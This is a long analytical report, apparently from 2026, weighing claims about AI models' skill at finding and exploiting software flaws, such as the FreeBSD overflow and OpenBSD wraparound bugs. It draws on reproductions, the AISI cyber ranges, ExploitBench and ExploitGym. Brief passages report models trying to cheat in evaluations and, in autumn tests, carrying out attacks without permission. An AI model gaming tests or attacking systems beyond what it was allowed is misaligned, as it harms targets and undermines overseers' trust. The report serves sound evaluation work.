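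The hashes could make such an audit stronger. If Anthropic hashed every finding before anyone reviewed it, an auditor could choose 100 at random and ask to read them in confidence. Anthropic could not pick the best ones or rewrite them afterwards. If 94 were real, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all findings that are real would be about 87% to 98%. The present ledger would not work because it leaves out most of the false alarms.

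Existing outside checks are narrower. AISI ran and published its own tests of Mythos Preview, but those tests do not verify Anthropic's account of its searches. The six security firms that review findings for Anthropic judge whether a flaw is real and how severe it is, not how much the search cost or how much people helped. Groups that rate AI companies have also found independent review lacking. A full audit would compete for scarce experts, since Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws. Checking 100 findings would add little work, given that the firms have already reviewed thousands, but reading the logs for signs of human help would take much longer.

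## Could cheaper models have done the same work?

Anthropic kept most of its April findings secret, but it described a few flaws that software makers had already fixed. Anyone could show the affected code to another model and see whether it found the same flaws. AISLE, the startup that sells AI security tools, published such a test within two days of the launch.

### AISLE's first experiment

AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, tried eight small or inexpensive models, most of them open-weight, on two of Anthropic's best-known examples. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* gives the results and links to the transcripts.

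The FreeBSD flaw is a buffer overflow. The server copies a credential from the network into a space with 96 bytes left, without checking that it fits. A credential can be up to 400 bytes long, so up to 304 bytes can spill into neighbouring memory. AISLE gave the models only the function that contains the flaw, and told them that it handles credentials from the network and that the sender sets their length. Each model got a single request and no tools. All eight found the overflow, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

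The OpenBSD flaw is subtler. Internet connections number their data with a counter that wraps round to zero after reaching its maximum. OpenBSD's code for comparing two of these numbers fails when they are about two billion apart, so an attacker can choose a number that passes two checks that no number should pass together. The system then empties a list and tries to attach a new entry to a deleted one, which crashes the machine. AISLE again supplied the function, and also added a hint to consider wraparound. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, traced the whole chain of errors. Kimi K2 traced part of it. Qwen3 32B had found the FreeBSD flaw and rated its severity correctly, but its output described the OpenBSD code as robust.

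Fort also asked seven of the models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. The prompt told them that two standard defences would not interfere. The results list all seven as recognising that those defences were missing, but this shows little more than that the models had processed the prompt.

A harder problem was fitting the attack into the space available. Mythos Preview's attack needed more than 1,000 bytes, so the model split it across 15 network requests. None of the cheaper models' answers included that solution, but some included other ways around the limit. DeepSeek R1's was a much shorter attack that would first gain administrator rights and do the rest afterwards. Fort did not try any of these ideas and warned that DeepSeek's might fail in practice.

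No model in the experiment built a working exploit, and none had to search a codebase. Fort acknowledges both limits.

### Sensitivity and specificity

After AISLE published its results, an X user named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. The model still reported a vulnerability.

In a follow-up on 9 April, AISLE ran both versions of the function through six models, three times each. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but called the repaired version safe in only 6 of 18. Three models got the repaired version wrong every time. The usual error was to claim that an attacker could get past the new check with a negative length, but that field cannot hold a negative number.

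In AISLE's check, the models' combined sensitivity (the share of flawed code they flagged) was 100%, and their specificity (the share of sound code they cleared) was 33%. A model that flagged all code would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so finding the flaw eight times out of eight means little without a test on sound code. However, the eight models also described the right overflow, which a model that flagged code at random could not have done.

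Specificity matters so much because most code is sound. Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 functions are flawed. A tool with AISLE's rates would flag all 10, along with about 6,660 sound ones, so a reviewer would read 667 reports for each real flaw. Even at 99% specificity, the tool would raise ten false alarms for each real flaw.

The models would probably do better than 33% on ordinary code, because the repaired function they were tested on looks almost the same as the faulty one. Their ranking also changes from one piece of code to another. AISLE had tested more than 25 models on a short program that looks open to a database attack but discards the attacker's input. GPT-OSS-20b correctly cleared it, while GPT-OSS-120b reported a critical flaw. On the repaired FreeBSD function, GPT-OSS-120b was correct and GPT-OSS-20b reported a flaw that wasn't there.

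### AISLE's whole-codebase scanner

AISLE then tested whether cheap models could find flaws without being given the right function. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple scanner called nano-analyzer. For each file, a model writes a briefing that covers, among other things, where outside data enters. It then uses the briefing to look for bugs. Finally, it reviews each suspected bug several times, and can search the rest of the code for evidence before deciding whether to keep it. The scanner never runs the code it examines.

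AISLE gave the scanner the whole 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the fix, three times for each of six models. It found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and did not report it in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired file. Three of the models had also taken part in the earlier check:

| Model | Function alone: found the flaw | Function alone: cleared the fix | Scanner: found the flaw | Scanner: cleared the fix |
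|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With the scanner, these models missed the flaw more often but raised fewer false alarms about the fix. Fort apparently counted a run on the repaired file as correct if it didn't report this flaw, so the table leaves out any other false alarms in the file.

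AISLE next spent ten hours scanning about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, the cheapest model OpenAI offered. Hundreds of findings passed the model's own review. With help from AI coding assistants, AISLE closely examined only the 30 to 40 findings with the highest confidence scores, and reported several real bugs. The maintainer of FreeBSD's file-sharing code confirmed one. FreeBSD's security team was still investigating another, a memory bug about 26 years old, when Fort wrote. Model use for all the scans and tests in the post cost under $100, not counting anyone's time.

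This is good evidence that cheap models can find new bugs in a large codebase, because nobody had told AISLE where they were. It is weaker evidence that the scanner would have found Anthropic's flaws. The scanner treats each file separately, so it should notice the FreeBSD flaw about as often in a full scan. But people would have read the finding only if it ranked in the top 30 or 40 out of hundreds, and Fort doesn't say where it would have ranked. Fort also doesn't report testing the scanner on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found in 2025.

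### Semgrep's test without hints

Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning tools, published a less favourable test on 17 April. *Needles and haystacks* (2026) covers Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as well as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, which Semgrep classes as open-source. Semgrep gave each model the whole file containing a flaw and a plain request to find the vulnerability. It ran each model eight times on each of the two flaws.

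None of these 80 runs produced a complete answer. On OpenBSD, Qwen's answers included the right function every time but made it the main finding only once. On FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven runs, but only after wrongly identifying something else first.

The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the relevant function. All three commercial models recognised the kind of bug in the FreeBSD function every time. On OpenBSD, most answers described part of the flaw, but only 4 of 40 mentioned the wraparound, which AISLE's prompt had hinted at.

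Semgrep concluded that the models could not find either flaw "without extremely revealing hints". That conclusion fits the OpenBSD flaw better than the FreeBSD one, for which the models needed no hint beyond the function itself. Semgrep also said that models reliably find such flaws when the prompt explains how the flaw works, and that AISLE's prompt did so. But even with the hint, only one of the eight models AISLE tested recovered the whole OpenBSD chain.

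Semgrep says its whole-file test followed Anthropic's method, but Anthropic ran its model about a thousand times in its OpenBSD search, and the model could run the software to test its ideas. Eight failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%. Semgrep gives no costs and doesn't say whether any of the other bugs the models reported were real.

### Independent runs

AISLE released its scanner, so others could check its results. A security trainer ran it with GPT-OSS-20b and Google's Gemma 4 31B, two open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics card. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* reports that the scanner at first missed the FreeBSD flaw with both models when scanning about 50 files, including the faulty one. Gemma cited a length check that was not in the code. GPT-OSS-20b flagged the flaw but judged it valid in only one of three reviews, so the scanner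 dropped it.

Repeating the test changed the result. Gemma caught the flaw in all 17 further scans of that file, and GPT-OSS-20b kept the finding in 11 of 14 further reviews. A single run can therefore be badly misleading, and even AISLE's three runs per model only roughly estimate the true rates.

False alarms were a more persistent problem. Gemma's scan produced 157 suspected bugs, and 30 remained after its review. clearbluejar read all 30 and found one real defect, but not the flaw Anthropic had described. An extra check for whether an attacker could reach each bug cut the list to 5. The flaw Anthropic had described passed that check five times out of five, but clearbluejar had to add it by hand because the original scan had missed it. The post doesn't describe any single run that began with the 50 files and ended with a short list containing the flaw. The whole project cost about $12.

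Vidoc Security, which also sells AI security tools, used stronger models in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. It ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which was a fifth of the price of Mythos Preview, three times each on five of Anthropic's examples. Vidoc chose the file, and the model divided it into chunks for separate AI agents to examine. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw, and another in the cryptography library Botan, in every run. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both had only partial success with FFmpeg and wolfSSL, another cryptography library.

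In Semgrep's whole-file test, the same Opus 4.6 had missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times. Vidoc may have marked answers more generously than Semgrep, but dividing the file probably helped a lot. This supports AISLE's argument that the software around a model matters as much as the model.

Vidoc's method would be expensive on a large codebase. Vidoc reports a cost of less than $30 per file. At $30 each, the 35,000 files in AISLE's FreeBSD scan would cost about $1 million, so somebody would first have to narrow them down. Vidoc did not attempt Anthropic's full FreeBSD exploit, and it gives no count of false alarms.

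### What is left of Anthropic's claim?

In April, Anthropic wrote that the few bugs it could discuss gave "a clear picture of a substantial leap". That claim now looks doubtful for finding flaws. The FreeBSD flaw is weak evidence of a leap, because much smaller models recognise it and AISLE's scanner can pick it out of a long file. The OpenBSD flaw is better evidence, but Opus 4.6 could also find it once Vidoc had chosen the file.

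In most of these tests, the testers already knew which file to examine and which answer to accept, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview had to pick its targets from a whole operating system. None of the tests made a fair comparison, which would give Mythos Preview and a cheaper model the same tools and budget, have them look for unknown flaws in the same software, and count both the real flaws and the false alarms.

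Semgrep came closer in August, when it tested a Mythos model on one of its own benchmarks. The benchmark covers a common fault in web software that lets users see other people's records, for instance by changing an ID number. *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports that Mythos found 20 of 144 real flaws. The open-weight GLM-5.2 found about 23 at $4.29 per run, and Claude Opus 5 found about 55. About four in five of the reports from Mythos and GLM-5.2 were correct.

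But Semgrep could use Mythos only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once. Semgrep also graded Mythos's answers by a different method. In the same benchmark, the share of flaws that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found varied 6.5-fold depending on the software around it. The result is therefore better evidence about the product than about the model, though it counts against any general claim that Mythos is best at finding flaws.

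The critiques in April did little to weaken the claim about exploits. The models AISLE tested described exploits but didn't build any, and Fort thinks a model such as Mythos may stand apart in its ability to invent delivery methods like the 15 requests. Semgrep's *Mythos* also identifies exploit generation as the area with the biggest jump.

Skill at writing exploits also helps with finding flaws, because a working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real. Testing flaws this way could therefore filter out many of the false alarms that the cheaper models produced. But a tool that kept only the flaws it could exploit would discard some real ones.

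Commentators often cited AISLE's first experiment as if cheap models had matched Mythos Preview. But Fort had written that the experiment did not show open models finding the FreeBSD flaw and turning it into an attack by themselves. AISLE is partly to blame for the confusion, since it summed up its findings as "the moat is the system, not the model", a much broader conclusion than a test on isolated functions could support.

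### How far behind are open-weight models?

The cheap models of April were soon out of date. In June, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and the gap of four to seven months that AISI measured in July comes from two results for that model. It matched Opus 4.6, released in February, on short cyber tasks, but got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November, on a long simulated network attack. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

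About two months after the Mythos launch, then, anyone could download a model roughly as good at short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which had found the OpenBSD flaw for Vidoc. But Opus 4.6 almost never built exploits on its own, and the open models were much further behind at building them. When UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench in July, the model never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

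Z.ai narrowed that gap in August with GLM-5.3. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own figures, in which the model scored 84.5% at finding and confirming flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so GLM-5.3's score does not mean it fully exploited half the flaws. Kimi K3 had scored 32% without a single full success. KrASIA reports that Z.ai considers GLM-5.3 better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation.

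Other groups have since seen GLM-5.3 build working attacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits by itself. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. With about $1,000 of computing, it built an attack that let a web page read any file on a visitor's computer. The fixes helped it locate the flaws, so this is mainly evidence of skill at building exploits.

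GLM-5.3 still trails the best closed models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security laboratory Irregular, more than any previous open model in those tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests.

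That figure does not necessarily mean the gap has widened since July. AISI counted the months between the release dates of comparable models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, seem to count back from late October. That would put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The lag would be about two months shorter if counted from GLM-5.3's release in August.

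Developers can also widen the gap on purpose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the new model's weights in the autumn. That does little to stop an attacker who already has a copy of GLM-5.3.

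## What do benchmarks and government tests establish?

Any claim that one model trails another by some number of months depends on tests run on both. The same tests should show whether Mythos Preview was the leap in exploit development that Anthropic described. In May 2026, the results seemed to conflict. On a new benchmark of browser flaws, Mythos Preview ran its own code on the target for 18 of 41 flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so for none. Yet many readers took AISI's results to mean that the two models were about equally capable.

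### AISI's challenges and cyber ranges

AISI's capture-the-flag challenges are self-contained puzzles that require skills such as attacking websites or reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled code). No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. In AISI's first test of Mythos Preview, the model solved expert-level challenges 73% of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

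The cyber ranges test whether a model can sustain a long attack. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The network is deliberately vulnerable and the model starts with access to it, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. "Cooling Tower" is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges.

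AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview. The first was an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before development finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, added results for a newer checkpoint, which Epoch AI identifies as the April version that Anthropic gave to Glasswing members.

| Model | "The Last Ones": attempts completed | "The Last Ones": average steps | "Cooling Tower": attempts completed |
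|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | None |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 6 of 10 | Shown only in a chart | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Shown only in a chart | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 of 32 | None |

Ten attempts per model are too few to rank models with similar success rates. If the April version and GPT-5.5 were equally good at the corporate range, their nine successes in 20 attempts would split six to three or more unevenly about 37% of the time. Mythos Preview also did better on "Cooling Tower", but a split of three to none would happen by chance about 21% of the time.

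AISI also uses its challenges to estimate time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured in expert working time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Growing from 16 minutes to a little over four hours would take 32 months at the first rate and about 19 months at the second.

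Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends, but AISI could not say by how much because its tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of the models' abilities. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time with that limit, and solved the sixth once AISI removed it.

The doubling-time estimate from before these two models is more robust. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. That doesn't test the accuracy of the task times, which AISI got by timing human experts on just over a third of the tasks and using experts' estimates for the rest.

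AISI deliberately keeps the token limit low because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a horizon. As a result, the test understates what the models can do. In a later study of computing budgets, no tested model could finish the range "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. With a limit of 2.5 million, every model would have failed it, regardless of skill.

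### Outside criticism of government tests

AISI had itself noted that its ranges lack defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. In *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, Quinn concluded from the first results that Mythos was less dangerous than Anthropic had implied. Quinn treated its three completions in ten attempts as a weakness, and suggested that its failure on "Cooling Tower" showed it lacked some exploitation skills.

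The April version succeeded on that range, which undercuts this second point. AISI had already warned that the early version got stuck on ordinary office systems, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Quinn was right that the tests can't show whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended company, but a failure within a fixed budget doesn't show that it couldn't.

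Testing on undefended networks makes attacks look easier than they would be against an alert company, while token limits make the models look weaker than they are. AISI also switches off the developers' filters for dangerous requests and gives the models internet access. These conditions suit a test of what a model can do, but they overstate what an ordinary customer can get from it.

Some critics want different tests altogether. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said current tests cover only the "bare bones fundamentals". He called public cyber benchmarks "useless" because Armadin's agents had beaten all of them within four weeks. Armadin sells AI-run attack testing, so it benefits if customers believe him. Axios also reports that AI laboratories object to the largely ad hoc way the US government tests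 their models, but doesn't specify their complaints.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by an intern at the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that CAISI coordinate tests of what novices, experts, organisations and states can achieve with and without a model. AISI has paid for one such trial, the RAND study, but AISI's cyber ranges test the AI working alone.

None of these critics reran AISI's tests or examined its tasks, and AISI's own list of limits is more specific than their objections. A better complaint is that AISI hasn't published some numbers it could release without helping an attacker. When Epoch AI tried to use the results, it had to read many of the scores off charts, and it left out the April version's success on "Cooling Tower" because AISI hadn't published an average number of steps.

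Outsiders also have to trust AISI on whether models cheated in its tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat. It also reports that staff read the transcripts by hand and know of no successful cheating in AISI's published results.

### Why did Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 look equal?

On 13 May, the Schneier on Security post *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) cited AISI's tests as evidence that GPT-5.5 and Mythos were comparable, and noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available. Others argued that if GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos and had been released without catastrophe, Anthropic must have exaggerated the danger.

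Part of the explanation is that people were comparing GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI considers those two very close, and each finished "The Last Ones" in three out of ten attempts. The people who saw no gap may have been right about that early version, but Glasswing members received a different one.

Many of the benchmarks were also saturated, meaning that leading models scored so near the maximum that the tests no longer distinguished them. For example, a test whose longest task takes an expert eight hours can't distinguish a model that can do any ten-hour task from one that can do any hundred-hour task. Epoch AI considers two widely used benchmarks saturated for Mythos Preview. These are Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, and CyberGym, in which a model has to make programs crash using 1,507 past flaws. A benchmark can be saturated at a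 score below 100% because some of its tasks may be faulty. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw.

Third, most of these tests did not isolate exploit construction. A crash in CyberGym proves only that the model can trigger a flaw. "The Last Ones" tests planning and persistence across a network as well as exploitation. The headline of the Schneier on Security post described AISI's results as a comparison of ability to find vulnerabilities, though the tests mix finding them with using them.

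### ExploitBench

Two benchmarks published in May measure exploit construction much more directly. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, giving them a description of each flaw and the fix for it. The engine's defences stayed on, including the V8 sandbox, which confines a web page's code to one area of memory. Each model had three runs per flaw of up to 300 turns each, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool.

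The benchmark divides an exploit into 16 abilities, grouped into five tiers. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in at least one of its three runs, without hints.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Run the faulty code (tier 5) | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw (tier 4) | 37 | 27 |
| Gain some control of memory inside the sandbox (tier 3) | 35 | 13 |
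| Get at memory beyond the sandbox (tier 2) | 21 | 2 |
| Redirect the program (tier 1) | 18 | 1 |
| Run the attacker's own code (tier 1) | 18 | 0 |

Mythos Preview leads the other model by about 1.4 times at triggering the flaw and by more than ten times at escaping the sandbox. A benchmark that only tests whether a model can cause a crash would therefore not measure most of the difference between them.

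Lee and Brumley's grading is hard to dispute. To get credit for running its own code, the model has to make the operating system rename the engine's main thread to a random string that changes every round, which ordinary JavaScript can't do. The exploit also has to work in three rounds with different memory layouts, so an address copied from one round is useless in the next.

The main results vary with the setup. In a second set of runs, the test software sent messages to models that had stopped early or were running out of turns. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* calls these messages human hints, but the software sent them automatically. Mythos Preview succeeded on 16 flaws in these runs, and Cheng and colleagues' figure of 21 combines both sets. GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw when it used OpenAI's coding tool, and later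 on two.

Mythos Preview also cost more, at an average of $204 per run against $51 for GPT-5.5. The limit on turns did not equalise spending, so GPT-5.5 could have had four runs for the price of one Mythos Preview run. Extra runs would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-5.5 never managed to run its own code in any of its three runs on any of the 41 flaws.

Success means control of roughly one browser tab, so an attacker would need a further exploit to complete an attack on the browser, as in Anthropic's Firefox test. The model also starts with the fix, so the test does not measure whether it can find unknown flaws.

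According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself and sent the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. Lee and Brumley published the transcripts only for publicly available models, which leaves out Mythos Preview. The joint UK and US test of Kimi K3 in July gives some independent support for the claim that closed models can build exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models averaged 76.2% in that test, but this group average doesn't confirm Mythos Preview's own score.

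### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a broader benchmark built from 898 past flaws. Academics designed it with help from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 in V8 | 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, 193 in the Linux kernel |
| What the model gets | A description and the fix | A description and an input that triggers the flaw |
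| Defences | On | Off in the main test |
| Limit | 300 turns | Two hours |
| Attempts per flaw | Three | One |
| Grading | Automatic, with partial credit | Pass or fail, partly by an AI judge |
| Mythos Preview | 18 of 41 | 157 of 898 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 41 | 120 of 898 |

A model passes if it runs code that lets it read a secret string and an AI judge decides that it used the assigned flaw. Mythos Preview passed 31% more often than GPT-5.5. Of the 95 flaws on which only one of them passed, Mythos Preview accounted for 66, a split that would be very unlikely if they were equally good. However, GPT-5.5 was ahead on the Linux kernel, by 22 to 12.

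The two models were almost level, at 226 and 210, when Wang and colleagues counted every secret string captured, including those a model reached through a different flaw. The stricter count is better for comparing skill on the same problem. But an attacker doesn't care which flaw works, so the looser count is arguably a better measure of the danger.

The gap between the models widens again with the defences on. Wang and colleagues switched on the standard defences and had each model repeat the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. On V8 alone, the figures were 17 and 3. This largely explains why ExploitBench, which keeps its defences on, shows a much larger gap. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the tasks that a model had failed, so 45 and 21 are not scores out of the full 898.

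The comparison was somewhat uneven. Cheng and colleagues say all the models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview got an extra file of instructions. Nobody has published a run of Mythos Preview without that file, so its effect is unknown.

Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials, and only a Claude model judged them. Two AI judges assessed most other models, and people settled disagreements. In a check against human experts, the Claude judge wrongly passed 2 of 28 exploits that used some other flaw. At that rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes. If the error rate were about 24%, the top of its 95% confidence interval, about 21 would be mistakes, still fewer than the model's lead of 37.

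Low scores can also understate a model's ability. Opus 4.7 succeeded on 7 flaws, against 15 for the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often classified a flaw as unexploitable and stopped. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (November 2026) examines how to improve agents' performance on long exploit tasks, using ExploitBench's tiers and counting the runs that reach at least the second-highest. Time limits can hide ability too. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours instead of two, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours.

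ExploitGym also weakens the argument from GPT-5.5's uneventful release, because the public did not have easy access to the skill the benchmark measured. The model's 120 successes on the benchmark came with OpenAI's safety filters off. With the filters on, OpenAI's system blocked 88.2% of attempts before the model used any tools, and the rest made no progress towards an exploit. Wang and colleagues used their ordinary prompts, so a determined attacker might have done better.

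### What if a third of the flaws can't be exploited?

Some of ExploitGym's 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI privately that they thought 60% to 70% could be exploited with the defences off. Epoch AI used the midpoint, 65%, which gives about 584 flaws.

Wang and colleagues list an exact version for every model they scored except Mythos Preview, where they leave the entry blank. Epoch AI attributes the result to the April version. If it came from the early version, the figure of 157 would probably understate the capability of the model Glasswing members had.

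| Flaws assumed exploitable | Number | Mythos Preview's success rate | GPT-5.5's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 898 | 17.5% | 13.4% |
| 70% | 629 | 25.0% | 19.1% |
| 65% | 584 | 26.9% | 20.6% |
| 60% | 539 | 29.1% | 22.3% |
| Only those that some model exploited | 239 | 65.7% | 50.2% |

The last row is an extreme case. Across all the runs, including the six-hour ones, the models together exploited 239 flaws, so at least that many are exploitable. The correction can make both models look much more capable, but it can't change Mythos Preview's relative lead of 31%, because both scores have the same denominator.

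The correction doesn't apply to the looser counts of 226 and 210, since the models reached some of those strings through flaws outside the list. It also doesn't apply with the defences on, when fewer flaws would be exploitable. ExploitBench needs much less correction because it uses only flaws that experts know or strongly suspect can lead to code execution.

### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test building exploits, into one index. It then compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

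Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead, meaning that at the usual pace of progress, a model as good would have been expected in November instead of April. GPT-5.5 came out about two weeks after Mythos Preview, and a model as good as GPT-5.5 would have been expected around late July. The index therefore puts the two models roughly three and a half months apart at the usual pace. Their intervals overlap, and Epoch AI gives no interval for the difference, so the index alone is modest evidence that Mythos Preview was better. ExploitBench is stronger evidence.

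Much of the data came from developers. Epoch AI says a lot of Mythos Preview's jump comes from four sources: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench, a test of stealing cryptocurrency from faulty smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money. Anthropic helped create SCONE-bench and ran Mythos Preview on every source except AISI's ranges. Epoch AI could not use AISI's "Cooling Tower" result, so the independent part of the jump comes from a single simulated network.

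Mythos Preview's SCONE-bench score may also come from a smaller test than the one Epoch AI describes. Epoch AI says the test has 405 contracts and gives the model 100%, citing a remark that it exploited every vulnerability tested. That remark closely matches one by Cheng and colleagues about an updated version with just 12 exploits. If the other models' scores come from the full set, the index compares results from two different tests. A perfect score on 12 exploits is also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

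Other parts of the index are also hard to check. The scores for several of OpenAI's tests come from OpenAI's own system cards. The security company XBOW, which had access to Mythos Preview, published a chart comparing six models on its private test of attacks on websites. Epoch AI read the values off the chart and could not confirm further details.

None of this shows that the index is wrong. ExploitBench is graded automatically, and its creators checked Anthropic's transcripts. But the confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that a developer chose a favourable setup, and Epoch AI gives no version of the index that excludes developer-produced scores. Such a version would most directly test how much the 7-month lead depends on Anthropic. Until someone publishes one, "several months ahead" is a safer reading than exactly seven.

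The index also provides little evidence about models' ability to find flaws, because Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for it that leading models had not saturated. The closest alternative was a private Anthropic test in which models search software for flaws and then try to exploit them. Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. Its lead was much larger on ExploitBench.

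### Newer models and harder tests

ExploitBench was itself saturated within four months. In May, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of the benchmark's 16 abilities, or 62%, with automatic hints. OpenAI then reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as many tokens. By September, Astra had scored 100%. These scores came from different testers and setups, so they may not be exactly comparable. But ExploitBench can no longer show how much better a new model is than Astra, which is one reason OpenAI's separate test on fresh V8 flaws was useful.

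Models still score differently on longer attacks. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attacks designed by Irregular, Anthropic reported scores of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5, its successor in June. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the open-weight Kimi K3 made progress on tasks in FrontierCyber, Irregular's harder set, but completed none. Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones", an easier range, in one of ten attempts, so results on an easy range could be a misleading guide to its performance on harder targets.

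AISI said in May that it was developing new ranges with active defences, and it has since compared a new range with an existing one. But by late November, it had posted no cyber capability scores on its blog since the Kimi K3 assessment in July. Its autumn posts about Astra and Mythos 5 covered attacks the models carried out without permission, which concern their behaviour more than their skill. The main public evidence on Astra's ability to build exploits therefore still comes from OpenAI.

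## What has use on real software and in real attacks shown?

ExploitBench and ExploitGym use flaws that people had already found and fixed. Companies and volunteers who scan their own code don't know how many flaws are left in it, so their results are harder to compare. People who doubt Anthropic's claims often cite curl, where Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, while people who believe them often cite Firefox, where it found 271.

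### curl and Firefox

Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms, according to Epoch AI. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* describes several false alarms and another issue that the curl project considered insignificant. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, up from 25 in January, and credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of them.

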